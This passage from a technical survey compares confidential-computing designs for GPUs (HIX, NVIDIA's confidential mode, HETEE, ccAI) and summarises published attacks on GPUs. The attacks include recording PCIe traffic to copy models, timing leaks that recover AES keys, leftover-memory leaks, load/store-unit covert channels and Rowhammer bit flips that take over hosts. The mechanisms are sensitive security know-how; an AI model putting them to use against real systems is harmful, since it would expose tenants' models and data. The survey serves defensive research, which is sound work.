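| Device identity | The root complex confirms that a device is physically present, but the GPU cannot identify itself | The GPU signs evidence with a key that NVIDIA has certified |
| Snooping on PCIe | Encrypts customers' data but not commands; physical attacks excluded | Encrypt data and commands, except for some control information |
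| Multi-GPU work | No direct transfers between GPUs | Direct transfers, encrypted on Blackwell but not in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode |
| Trusted computing base | Processor with SGX, root complex, PCIe switches, GPU, and an enclave with the GPU driver | Processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, GPU and its firmware, and the whole virtual machine, including its operating system and the GPU driver |
| Overhead | 26.8% on average for nine short programs on a GTX 580 | From almost nothing to well over a third, depending on the model, software and load |
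| Availability | A prototype with emulated hardware | On sale and for rent in the cloud |
| Reliance on the vendor | Processor maker for the new hardware and attestation; GPU maker for the driver in the enclave | Processor maker for the virtual machine's protection; NVIDIA for keys, firmware, expected measurements and revocation |

The confidential GPUs are stronger against an attacker with physical access. NVIDIA's design detects fake GPUs and altered commands, which HIX cannot do, and customers no longer have to trust the root complex or the switches.

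It is harder to say which design has the smaller TCB. HIX protects the customer's program in its own enclave, separate from any operating system. In NVIDIA's design, a flaw in the virtual machine's operating system can expose everything the clinic sends to the GPU. But HIX relies on one shared driver to protect all customers' data, while each confidential virtual machine has its own driver. Both designs require trust in a large amount of code from the GPU's maker that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

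The two designs cannot be ranked by overhead either, because no one has run the same program on both. In both, most of the overhead comes from moving data.

Customers have to trust NVIDIA for more than the chip itself. NVIDIA also signs the firmware, certifies the keys and publishes the measurements that count as correct. If it approved firmware with a flaw or a back door, attestation would still succeed. A HIX customer would have to trust Intel in much the same way.

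*Confidential LLM Inference* notes that NVIDIA does not support confidential mode on the A100 and older models, so owners of those cards need a new one to use it, and possibly a new processor. HIX would let them keep their card, but it needs a machine that no manufacturer sells.

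## 2020 and 2025: A guard on the PCIe link

A data centre can put a trusted security controller on the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU instead of replacing either one. Two systems, HETEE (Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment) and ccAI, do this. They differ mainly in where the GPU's driver runs. HETEE moves it to the controller's side of the link, while ccAI leaves it in the customer's confidential virtual machine.

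### HETEE takes the GPU away from the host

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) described the first version of HETEE, a tamper-resistant box that contains GPUs, PCIe switches and the security controller, a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. The controller alone sets the switches' routing tables, through a separate management port, so a host can detect only the devices that the controller assigns to it. Unlike HIX, which uses a lockdown to stop the host from changing the route, HETEE never gives the host control of the switches.

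When nobody needs protection, the host uses the GPUs as usual. A protected job goes as follows:

1. The customer verifies the controller's software through remote attestation, agrees on a key with it and requests a certain number and type of GPUs.
2. The controller takes a GPU from the host, if necessary by forcing the host to stop its work there. It changes the routing so that the GPU disappears from the host's address space and appears in the controller's.
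3. It clears the GPU of everything the host may have left there.
4. The customer sends an encrypted and signed program, followed by encrypted data, to a task queue. This queue is part of the controller's memory, and the host has no other way to communicate with the controller.
5. The controller checks and decrypts the tasks, runs the program with the ordinary GPU driver and CUDA, and returns encrypted results.
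6. It clears the GPU again before anyone else can use it.

Because the driver runs inside the box, its commands to and from the GPU are hidden from the host. Zhu and colleagues say those commands could leak information even if encrypted. They expect the design to reveal to the host only how long a task takes and when encrypted data arrives, but leave a thorough analysis for later.

The design depends on cleaning the GPU properly, which the team tested on an NVIDIA TITAN X. NVIDIA's reset command took 975 milliseconds and cleared the GPU's memory, but the team could not determine what else it cleared. The team's own programs overwrote the registers, memory and caches in about 94 milliseconds in total. Switching off the power clears everything but takes minutes, so the team suggests combining its programs with NVIDIA's reset functions.

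HETEE trusts the GPU's firmware without checking it and leaves it out of the attestation evidence, even though the GPU regularly goes back to a host that may be hostile. HIX is stricter here, because its GPU enclave measures the card's BIOS before use.

### What HETEE's prototypes measured

The 2019 prototype used four Tesla M40 GPUs and an FPGA as the controller. The FPGA's Arm processor could not run NVIDIA's driver and CUDA, so the controller decrypted each task and sent it back to the host, which ran the GPU software. The prototype also used an ordinary PCIe bridge instead of the configurable switch. It therefore allowed speed measurements but provided no isolation.

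Zhu and colleagues ran six image-recognition networks with 5 to 138 million parameters. Throughput fell by 12.3% on average for inference and 9.9% for training. The time to process a single request rose by 121% on average, although a finished system would avoid the extra copying between the FPGA and the host.

HETEE slowed small jobs the most. AlexNet, an early network with only eight layers, kept 60% of its normal throughput with batches of 16 images and 94% with batches of 64. On four GPUs under HETEE, ResNet152 with batches of 64 ran 2.97 times as fast as on one unprotected GPU, close to the 3.17 times it reached on four unprotected GPUs. AlexNet with batches of 16 gained no speed from the additional GPUs under HETEE.

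The team estimated that the controller, two switch chips and circuit boards for eight GPUs would cost $2,779. That is about 4% of the cost of eight Tesla V100s at the prices the team used, though the estimate leaves out the tamper-resistant box.

A year later, *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) extended the design to a whole server rack. It shrank the controller's software by moving the GPU driver and the machine-learning software to small servers in the same device, each of which serves one protected job. The controller verifies a job's server when the job starts, and restores the server and its GPUs to a clean state when the job ends. On a new hardware system, ResNet152 lost at most 2.17% of its throughput for inference and 0.95% for training.

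ResNet152 is a favourable case because it does a lot of computation per image. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) put HETEE's overhead for the much smaller GoogLeNet at more than 2×. They also explain that HETEE's designers removed the chip holding each small server's start-up code and wired its connections to the controller, so that the controller could monitor start-up and verify the server. This check shows that the server loaded a signed operating system, but not that the operating system is free of flaws, so the operating system belongs to the TCB.

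HETEE works with unmodified processors and GPUs but needs other special equipment: switches that can reassign devices between machines, servers with altered circuit boards, and the box around them. Developers must also package code and data as HETEE tasks and write a program that fetches its input from one buffer and puts its results into another, so the clinic could not run its existing CUDA program unchanged.

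Dhar and colleagues, from Huawei and ETH Zurich, replaced HETEE's small servers with confidential virtual machines, which did not exist in this form when HETEE appeared. The customer's software and the device driver run in the virtual machine, and a controller in each rack decrypts the data for accelerators that have no protection of their own. The controller records which devices belong to which job and lets only devices on the same job exchange data. It can also forward encrypted data to a controller in another rack. Machine-learning, database and file-system workloads ran 1.5% to 5% slower on average. The driver needs a small change.

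### ccAI inspects every packet

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) designed *ccAI* to avoid changing the driver as well. The team came from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group. *ccAI*'s controller plugs into a server's PCIe port, and the GPU connects to the controller instead of to the server, so everything that enters or leaves the GPU over PCIe passes through the controller.

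The design relies on the packet format that all PCIe devices share. GPUs from different makers have different registers, page tables and drivers, but they all exchange data in these packets. Each packet has a header with its type, the requester, the destination and an address, and many also carry a payload. The controller can read the header without knowing what the GPU will do with the payload.

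It looks up each header in two tables. The first table makes a rough selection by packet type and requester. If none of its rules allows the packet, a final rule discards it. The second table also considers the destination and the address, and determines which of these actions the controller takes:

| Packets | Action |
|---|---|
| From an unauthorised program or device | Discard |
| Customer data, weights and results | Encrypt or decrypt the payload and check it for tampering |
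| Commands, register settings and code that is not secret | Check for tampering and check some of the values, such as the location of the GPU's page table |
| Interrupts, status messages and read requests | Forward unchanged |

Each rule takes up 32 bytes, and the prototype reserves 4 kilobytes for both tables, enough for 128 rules. Authorised users can change the rules while the system is running. The software encrypts new rules before sending them, so the host cannot add one that lets its own packets through.

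Because an unmodified GPU driver doesn't encrypt data for this controller, Wang and colleagues add a kernel module, the adaptor, to the operating system in the confidential virtual machine. The adaptor encrypts data on its way to the GPU and decrypts the results. It has about 2,100 lines of code, and the attestation software in the virtual machine has another 1,000. The customer still has to trust the rest of the virtual machine, including Linux, the GPU driver and CUDA, as with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

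### Uploading the weights

Suppose the clinic rents a server with an A100 behind a ccAI controller. The clinic has verified the system and sent its model's encrypted weights to its virtual machine, which has decrypted them.

1. The clinic's program calls CUDA's usual copy function, and NVIDIA's driver prepares a transfer to the GPU.
2. The controller collects the address and size of the transfer and writes them to a buffer in the virtual machine's memory.
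3. The adaptor reads these details, finds the weights, encrypts them with AES and places the result in a bounce buffer.
4. When all the weights are ready, the adaptor notifies the controller with a single write.
5. The encrypted weights cross the PCIe link in many packets. The controller's first table recognises the virtual machine as an authorised sender. In an example that Wang and colleagues give, the second table lists addresses 0x1000 to 0x5000 as sensitive data, so a packet for address 0x2000 needs decryption.
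6. The controller separates the payload from the header and finds the authentication tag that belongs to it. It decrypts and checks the payload, then puts the packet back together.
7. It sends the packet to the A100, which receives ordinary plaintext.

The controller encrypts results before they reach the server's PCIe link, and the adaptor decrypts them in the virtual machine.

### Rejecting a forged packet

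An attacker who controls the host's operating system could order a disk to read the weights directly from GPU memory, and HIX does not block this. In ccAI, the disk's request has to pass through the controller. The packet's header lists the disk as the requester, and the controller discards the packet because no rule in the first table allows this.

An attacker with an interposer on the PCIe link could forge a packet that names the clinic's virtual machine as its sender. Suppose the packet contains a command for address 0x8500 that would make the GPU use a page table of the attacker's choice. It gets through the first table, but the second marks commands to addresses 0x8000 to 0x9000 for a tamper check. The attacker can't produce a valid tag without the key, so the check fails. Replaying a genuine packet also fails, because the controller checks the order of packets.

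A forged read request would reach the GPU, since the controller forwards such requests unchanged. The GPU would reply with data from its memory. Because this data is sensitive, the controller should encrypt the reply before it leaves, so the attacker would gain nothing from it.

The cryptographic checks probably matter more than the sender's name in the header. The virtual machine and the host's operating system both access the GPU through the same root complex, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how the controller can tell their packets apart. They also do not explain how each command gets its tag if the driver is unmodified. NVIDIA's driver writes to the GPU's doorbell register without calling the operating system, so the adaptor, which is part of that operating system, would have to intercept these writes.

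Commands also cross the link in readable form, because the controller checks them only for tampering. The controller treats GPU kernels the same way unless the customer classifies them as secret. An eavesdropper could use this traffic to work out the structure of the clinic's model, though not its weights. The H100's driver encrypts both commands and kernels.

### Attestation and the reset between jobs

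The controller contains a security module similar to a TPM. When the controller starts, this module decrypts the controller's firmware and circuit configuration, measures each part and records the results. The customer agrees on a session key with the system, sends a fresh random number and gets back a signed report covering the firmware of both the processor and the controller. The signing key changes at each start, and a permanent key from the manufacturer authenticates the module.

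An ordinary GPU can't provide evidence of its own, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking it with SAGE, the timed checksum by Ivanov and colleagues, or asking GPU makers to provide a direct connection to the security module. But SAGE has to be adapted to each GPU model, so it poorly suits a system meant to work with any accelerator. The threat model assumes that the GPU's firmware is genuine and harmless, so in practice a customer would have to trust whoever installed the card.

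When a job ends, the controller resets the GPU to clear its memory, registers, caches and stored address translations. It can trigger a cold reset of the card or, if the GPU supports a software reset, have the adaptor send the commands for one. A software reset needs a working virtual machine, so if the hypervisor kills the virtual machine during a job, the controller has to use a cold reset. Unlike with HIX, the rest of the machine can keep running.

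### Tests with five accelerators

The prototype ran on a 96-core Intel server, with an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA as the controller. Wang and colleagues connected five accelerators to it, one at a time: NVIDIA's A100, T4 and GeForce RTX 4090, the S60 GPU from the Chinese company Enflame, and Tenstorrent's N150d, a chip built specifically for neural networks. All five worked with their makers' own drivers. This is good evidence for ccAI's compatibility, its main advantage over the earlier designs.

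Most of the speed tests used Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the A100. With one request at a time and prompts of 64 to 2,048 tokens, a complete answer took between 0.05% and 0.71% longer. The next table shows what happened with 128-token prompts when the model handled several requests together:

| Requests at once | Complete answer | First token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50% | +3.45% |
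| 3 | +0.71% | +5.34% |
| 6 | +0.58% | +3.02% |
| 12 | +1.53% | +0.60% |
| 24 | +5.15% | +3.93% |
| 48 | +5.67% | +1.48% |
| 96 | +5.32% | +0.79% |

Wang and colleagues summarise these results as an overhead of 0.05% to 5.67% across all measures. That range is correct for complete answers, but the wait for the first token rose by up to 6.13%, with a single prompt of 512 tokens. The difference has little practical importance. The jump between 12 and 24 requests matters more, because a busy service would normally handle many requests at once. The researchers do not explain this jump.

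They also tested nine models with 1.3 to 83 billion parameters on the A100, using single requests of 512 tokens. The slowdown ranged from 0.02% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters to 4.76% for one with 32 billion. It did not grow steadily with the number of parameters, and the largest model, Babel-83B, slowed by 2.84%. But Babel was compressed to 2 bits per weight, or about 21 gigabytes, which made it smaller in memory than the 32-billion-parameter model, at 8 bits per weight and about 32 gigabytes. The test is therefore weaker evidence about large models than the parameter counts suggest.

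Answers took 0.34% to 2.40% longer across the five accelerators. The T4 and the N150d ran the smallest model, OPT-1.3B, because they had too little memory for Llama-2-7B.

A slower PCIe link had a clearer effect. When the researchers halved the link's speed, ccAI's overhead for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.68% to 4.55%, more than six times as much. Halving the number of lanes as well left it at 4.45%. They nevertheless conclude that ccAI adds no more overhead when bandwidth is limited. In another test, the GPU had so little free memory that it had to keep moving its KV cache to main memory and back. Performance fell to about 83% of normal even without ccAI, and adding ccAI lowered it by less than two more percentage points.

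Without the adaptor's optimisations, Llama-2-7B took roughly eight to ten times as long to answer. An early version of the adaptor repeatedly queried the controller for the details of each transfer and notified it after every small piece of data. The final version does both in batches, encrypts with the processor's AES instructions and can spread the work over several cores. Wang and colleagues did not measure these changes separately, so their results don't show which helped most.

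### How far the measurements go

The tests concentrate on answering prompts after a language model's weights are on the GPU. This stage moves the least data, since a prompt and its answer amount to a few kilobytes. Wang and colleagues did not test training. They also report no times for loading a model, even though encrypted transfers slow NVIDIA's confidential GPUs most when a service switches between models. They do not say whether the unprotected system in their comparison ran in a confidential virtual machine. If it did, the figures exclude the virtual machine's overhead.

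Their comparison with the H100 is weaker still. They contrast ccAI's overhead of 0.05% to 5.67% with more than 20% for the H100's confidential mode, and attribute the difference to ccAI's more selective encryption. But the H100 figure comes from two other studies with different software and loads. The 4.4% to 7.5% that *Confidential LLM Inference* reports for Llama2 7B is not far from ccAI's results with 24 or more requests. The H100 is also faster than the A100, so the same delay takes up a larger share of its running time. Only a test of both systems with the same model and load could show which adds less overhead.

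ccAI's prototype also protects just one GPU per controller, and each GPU belongs to one virtual machine. Wang and colleagues expect that a later version could serve several GPUs or several customers, because PCIe identifies each device by a number. However, NVLink traffic between GPUs doesn't pass through a PCIe controller, so ccAI could neither filter nor encrypt it. Many data-centre GPUs don't plug into a PCIe slot at all but use NVIDIA's SXM connector. The researchers think they could adapt ccAI to such connectors if the data travels in units like PCIe packets and the format is public.

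The threat model leaves out side channels. Encryption covers a packet's payload but not its header, so anyone watching the link can see when data moves, how much and to which address. HETEE reveals less because the driver's exchanges with the GPU stay inside the box. ccAI leaves the driver in the virtual machine, which lets existing programs run unchanged but puts all these exchanges on a link the attacker can watch.

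### The box as a substitute for a protected chip

An A100 cannot decrypt PCIe traffic, so a controller has to do it before the data reaches the card. The last stretch of the link then carries the clinic's weights and patient records in plaintext, and an attacker who attaches an interposer there can read everything. The same is true of cards such as the T4, whose memory chips are on the circuit board. An H100 avoids the exposed stretch of link by decrypting inside the chip.

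HETEE, ccAI and the design by Dhar and colleagues all answer this problem with a sealed enclosure, but they differ in what happens when someone opens it:

- For HETEE, Zhu and colleagues list existing techniques without choosing among them. They range from cabinet locks with fingerprint readers to wire mesh around the circuits, fuses that destroy the electronics and metal-oxide films that burn them.
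- Dhar and colleagues use small processors with pressure and vibration sensors. If these detect tampering, the system resets the controller and the devices.
- In ccAI, sensors measure pressure and temperature in the chassis. The security module reads them at intervals and records the result, which the customer can request as part of the attestation evidence.

ccAI's version detects an intrusion but does not necessarily stop it. Wang and colleagues do not describe a mechanism that erases the keys or the GPU's memory as soon as someone opens the chassis. A customer who requests evidence only at the start of a job would learn of the intrusion too late. A direct link from the sensors to the reset that already follows each job could close this gap, provided the sensors react before the attacker reaches the wires.

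The enclosure also changes whom the customer has to trust. NVIDIA builds the H100's protection into the chip, so a technician can install the card without being able to read its data. With ccAI, someone has to install an ordinary card in the chassis and seal it. If the cloud company's own staff do this, they could add an interposer before the sensors start working, and every later report would show an intact chassis. An independent company could seal the chassis instead, but would have to do so again after every repair. Neither the 2019 HETEE paper nor the ccAI paper reports testing an enclosure by trying to break into it.

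The controller does not need such a box to protect against hostile software, because the host's programs cannot reach the wires behind the controller, and the controller's filter also stops requests from other devices. A company that runs its own servers in a locked room and worries mainly about intruders in its operating system could therefore get much of ccAI's benefit from the controller alone.

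ccAI may already have left the laboratory. The slides in which Wang and colleagues present the system announce that a ccAI product "is released". They do not name the product or a customer, or specify whether it includes the sealed chassis.

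## 2020 to 2026: Leaks and faults in the GPU and its link

HIX, Honeycomb and ccAI all assume that the GPU works correctly, and HIX also assumes that nobody taps the link to it. Since 2020, several groups have cast doubt on these assumptions by attacking ordinary GPUs. Some attackers tapped the PCIe link or controlled the host, while others were customers who shared the GPU and had no special privileges on the machine.

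### Copying a model from PCIe traffic

In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) stole complete neural networks by recording PCIe traffic. In their scenario, a company sells devices, such as surveillance equipment, that contain a private model, and a customer wants to copy the model to avoid the licence fee. The customer has physical access to the device and can connect a PCIe analyser, which records packets, between the processor and the GPU. Protecting the host with SGX doesn't help, because the attack doesn't touch the host's software or memory.

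The weights cross the link in plaintext, but they are hard to find in the recording. NVIDIA doesn't document its command format, packets arrive out of order, and only 1% to 2% of the millions of packets are useful. So the team first studied its own models. It found that each type of layer uses its own GPU kernel. The kernel's code also crosses the link, which reveals which type of layer is running. The launch commands contain the layer's settings and the addresses of its weights.

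The team tested three image-recognition networks on three GeForce cards, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. After recording the traffic as a network classified a single image, they could rebuild the network in 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals, at 98.25% for a small network that reads digits, 93.59% for VGG and 91.45% for ResNet. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which a network uses during training but not afterwards.

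The analyser could store 4 gigabytes of traffic in each direction. The traffic for a 500-megabyte version of VGG16 slightly exceeded this, because PCIe and the GPU add a lot of other data to the weights. Zhu and colleagues point to analysers with 64 gigabytes of storage and suggest recording larger models in parts over several runs, but they did not test this. An attacker would probably need both the larger storage and several runs to copy one of today's large language models.

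Encrypting the traffic would stop the attack, but Zhu and colleagues consider this difficult because commodity GPUs lack the hardware for it. They also found weaknesses in the alternatives. For example, an attacker can filter out decoy commands, and moving some layers to the CPU would make the model much slower.

HIX, Honeycomb and ccAI encrypt the clinic's weights and patient records on the link, but an analyser could still read the launch commands and work out the model's structure. An analyser between ccAI's controller and the GPU could record everything. Graviton encrypts the commands too, as do NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, with small exceptions. Slalom hides only the inputs, so an analyser could copy the weights.

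### What the timing of GPU work reveals

Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not when it happens or how long the GPU works on it. In 2020, Hunt, Jia and colleagues published Telekine, a system for using cloud GPUs securely, and built an attack to show why it was needed. According to Zhu and colleagues, the attack predicts an image classifier's results from the running times of its GPU kernels. The host can observe these times without a key or tapping a wire. If the clinic sent encrypted X-rays to a rented GPU, the host might learn something about the diagnosis without seeing the images.

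Telekine sends commands of a fixed size on a fixed schedule, so the host sees the same pattern whatever the input. This slows the program because the schedule has to allow for the slowest case. If a step takes 2 milliseconds for half of all images and 3 for the other half, the schedule must allow 3 milliseconds for every image, 20% more than the average of 2.5. Small messages also take up as much of the link as large ones. Language models are a further problem because their answers vary in length. To hide the length of a short answer from the host, the program would have to keep sending commands after the answer had ended.

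GPU timing depends on data partly because of how the chip reads its memory. Han and Talbot (2026) measured this on NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*. The load/store unit handles memory accesses in each of the GPU's multiprocessors. Threads run in groups of 32, and a single load instruction can fetch a different value for each thread. Four lookup units first check whether the values are in the cache, each handling one cache line (a block of 128 bytes) per clock cycle. The values then come from 32 memory banks, and a bank that has to deliver several different words does so one at a time.

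If all the values are in the cache, a load on the A100 or H100 takes the following number of clock cycles:

latency = base + (T − 1) + 2(b − 1)

Here, T is the number of cache lines the busiest lookup unit must check, and b is the number of different words the busiest bank must deliver. For 4-byte values, the base is 32 cycles. If the 32 threads read neighbouring values from one cache line, T and b are both 1, and the load takes 32 cycles. In the worst case, both are 32, and the load takes 32 + 31 + 62 = 125 cycles.

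When a program uses secret data to choose which addresses it reads, its running time depends on the secret. Han and Talbot used this to recover complete AES-128 keys from a GPU program that encrypts with lookup tables. Their attacker is a customer of an encryption service who submits many texts and compares the encryption times with the times expected for each possible value of a key byte. On the H100, the attack needed 25 million samples when it relied on bank delays, and 1 million when it relied on the lookup units, against a version of the program that avoids bank delays. Han and Talbot took the times directly from the GPU, and a real attacker would need more samples because of noise from the rest of the system.

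This attack is relevant to HIX because HIX runs AES on the GPU's ordinary cores. It would not work unchanged, because HIX's OCB method combines each block with additional secret values. Nobody has reported trying it. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs encrypt bulk data with dedicated hardware in their copy engines, so this leak should not affect those transfers.

### Data that the last program left behind

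GPUs do not always clear their memory between programs, so one tenant can sometimes read another's secret without measuring anything. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two earlier studies of this leftover data. In 2014, Lee, Kim and colleagues recovered web pages that a browser had displayed. In 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf published LeftoverLocals, which recovers a language model's answers from local memory, the small, fast memory that threads on the same core share.

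The remedy is to clear everything before the next program starts, including the registers and the memory inside the cores. HIX, ccAI and the H100 all clear the GPU's memory between customers. On a commodity GPU, a hostile host can read the data while the program is still running, so it doesn't need the data left behind.

### Sharing a core with another program

Clearing memory does not isolate programs that run at the same time. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets kernels from different processes run on a GPU simultaneously, even on the same multiprocessor. Han and Talbot found that one program can then keep the load/store unit so busy that a program launched later hardly gets access to it. Each of the later program's loads waits about 32,768 clock cycles, or roughly 20 microseconds at typical GPU speeds.

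A kernel finishes only when its last block of threads does, so delaying a single block delays the whole kernel. Using one group of 32 threads, the attacker slowed a matrix multiplication by a factor of 750 on the A100 and 557 on the H100, but only 3.7 on the V100. A test program that read nothing from memory was barely affected. The attack could make a shared GPU almost useless for deep learning, though it reveals no data.

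The load/store unit also allows two programs to communicate secretly. One keeps the unit busy to send a 1 and leaves it idle to send a 0, and the other reads the bits by timing its own loads. Across the whole GPU, this channel reached 44 megabits per second on the H100, 27 on the A100 and 20 on the V100, with an error rate below 1%. At the H100's rate, malicious code in a library used by the clinic's program could send a 3-kilobyte patient record to another tenant's program in about half a millisecond, even without network access.

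Multi-Instance GPU stops the slowdown attack by giving each tenant separate multiprocessors, but tenants can then share the GPU less flexibly. Han and Talbot suggest that future hardware could instead give waiting programs a fair turn. In HIX, customers' kernels take turns on the GPU, so two customers would not compete for the same load/store unit at the same time.

### One flipped bit in a neural network

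Taking turns does not help against Rowhammer, because every tenant's data stays in GPU memory while another tenant's kernel runs. Memory chips store each bit as a charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Frequently accessing one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, so a program can change data it has no permission to access. The chips regularly refresh every row to restore its charge. Many also track the most frequently accessed rows and give their neighbours an extra refresh, but they can track only a limited number of rows.

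Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary main memory for more than a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first showed it on a discrete GPU. They tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs and found eight bit flips on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found none on the A100, whose HBM2e memory is inside the GPU's package, or on a laptop RTX 3080 with a different kind of GDDR6 chip.

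They then attacked another tenant's five image-recognition networks on the A6000. The two tenants took turns on the GPU, and error correction was off. The networks stored each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Changing the first bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.02 becomes about 1,311. One such weight can distort all the network's later calculations.

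Before the attack, the networks classified between 57% and 80% of the images correctly. A single flip in the first bit of an exponent reduced this to 0.12% or less. The reduced accuracy is from the most damaging of 50 attempts per network, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were enough on average to remove more than 99% of the accuracy. Two other flips were in the fraction, where they changed the weight by no more than 6.25% and had almost no effect. The team found no flip that could do similar damage to networks with 32-bit weights.

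A clinic would soon notice a model that gets almost everything wrong, so a smaller change could be more dangerous. Earlier studies had used bit flips on ordinary processors to insert backdoors into neural networks, but GPUHammer did not attempt this.

The A6000 can detect and correct errors in its memory, and Lin and colleagues expected this to stop their attack. Turning on error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported that NVIDIA responded to the attack by advising customers to turn it on.

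### From the GPU to the whole machine

In 2026, three groups used Rowhammer to change the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. The GPU keeps these tables in its own memory, and a flipped bit can make an entry point to a different physical address. The attacker can then access all of the GPU's memory, including other tenants' data, and from there main memory.

Graviton and Honeycomb check every page-table change the driver requests, but they do not guard against a flipped bit, which changes an entry without any request. HIX does not guard against this either. Its GPU enclave manages the tables correctly, but the contexts that separate its customers depend on those tables staying intact.

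The GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks could take over the host only if the IOMMU was off, because the IOMMU can block the GPU from accessing most of main memory. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS. GPUBreach, an attack from the University of Toronto, worked even with the IOMMU on.

Error correction still stopped all three, because they caused few flips and could not put two close enough together. The Toronto group then found a way to concentrate the accesses on the rows next to the target while still misleading the tracker. They called the new attack GPUThor. The table shows how many flips each attack caused on the A6000 without error correction. The figures come from tests of parts of the memory:

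| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

Taking over a machine with an A6000 took almost 22 hours with the GPUHammer method, most of it spent looking for a suitable bit flip, but only 1.1 minutes with GPUThor. GPUThor also worked on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 was the most vulnerable, with about 378,000 flips per gigabyte.

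### When error correction fails

The A6000 appears to store one byte of error-correction code for every 16 bytes of data. The code can correct one wrong bit among the 16 bytes and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like a single error in a fourth bit. The GPU then flips that bit as well and continues with corrupted data.

In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues attacked four memory banks of an A6000 with error correction on. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one error that the GPU corrected wrongly and kept running.

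A detected error ends every program on the card, which then needs a reset. If each recovery takes 18 minutes, as an earlier study of cloud GPUs found, a persistent attacker could keep the GPU out of service more than a fifth of the time. The GPU also replaces the affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error in one bank came within 18 hours, and the A6000 then reported itself as defective.

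Both kinds of error also let the team take over the host. After a detected error, the GPU's kernels keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted page table. This was long enough for a takeover when the IOMMU was off. A wrongly corrected error does not stop the program, so the attack had unlimited time and succeeded even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable errors took about four days, but the attack took less than two minutes.

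The A6000 is the only card on which the researchers demonstrated the takeover with error correction on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that it works on all four cards. They rented the other three in the cloud, where the provider did not let them turn error correction on, so they inferred the danger from the pattern of bit flips. The A5000 had 306 pairs of flips within 16 bytes and two groups of three, while the A4000 and A4500 had pairs but no groups of three.

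### Which GPUs are affected, and what NVIDIA advises

GPUThor caused no flips on several other NVIDIA cards:

- The A10, L4, L40, a laptop RTX 3080 and the Ada generation of RTX workstation cards, all with GDDR6.
- The GeForce RTX 4090, with GDDR6X.
- The A30, with HBM2 inside the GPU's package.

These cards may still be vulnerable. The researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory on each, and the chips may have defences that a different pattern of accesses could bypass. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor reports a test on the H100 or a Blackwell GPU.

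Lin and colleagues also warn that the A100 and newer server GPUs use error correction of similar strength, so three flips close together could still lead to a takeover. The Next Web treats this as an open question about the GPUs that trained many of today's models. An attacker would first have to cause those flips, which neither study managed on the A100 or A30.

NVIDIA published new advice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network of shared computers for research, NVIDIA recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU, and using data-centre GPUs where security matters most. It also advises operators to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how they share GPUs. A new driver alone cannot fix the problem.

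NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This is true for the attack based on detected errors, but the attack based on a wrongly corrected error worked with the IOMMU on. Monitoring is also incomplete because the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The researchers think stronger error correction or better defences in the memory chips are necessary, and neither can be added to a card already in use.

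The safest choice for now is to avoid sharing a GPU with untrusted tenants. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues expect two NVIDIA features to stop one tenant from changing another's data, though they tested neither. Confidential mode assigns the whole GPU to a single virtual machine, and Multi-Instance GPU gives each tenant separate memory channels.

### The attacks compared with four designs

These studies attacked ordinary GPUs, so the entries below are inferences from how each design works. "Excluded" means the design's threat model leaves out the attack. "Resisted" means the design has a feature that should stop the attack, and "exposed" means it has no such feature. "Untested" means neither the design's description nor an experiment shows whether it would stop the attack.

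ccAI and the confidential GPUs resist attacks from other tenants mainly because each GPU serves one customer at a time. HIX and Honeycomb let customers share a GPU, so Rowhammer could get past their separation if the card's memory is vulnerable. Nobody has reported trying this on the cards in their prototypes.

| Attack | HIX | Honeycomb | ccAI | NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
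| Someone taps the PCIe link to copy weights | Excluded, though the weights are encrypted | Resisted | Resisted before the controller, exposed after it | Resisted |
| Someone taps the PCIe link to learn the model's structure | Excluded | Exposed | Exposed | Resisted |
| The host infers inputs from the timing of GPU work | Excluded | Untested | Excluded | Untested |
| The next tenant reads leftover data | Resisted | Untested | Resisted | Resisted |
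| Another tenant exploits the load/store unit | Excluded | Untested | Resisted | Resisted |
| Another tenant flips bits in GPU memory | Untested | Untested | Resisted | Resisted |

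## 2018 to 2026: Attacks on the processor and on attestation

Most of the designs above need a working TEE on the processor. HIX, SAGE and Slalom use SGX, Honeycomb uses SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs use either TDX or SEV-SNP.

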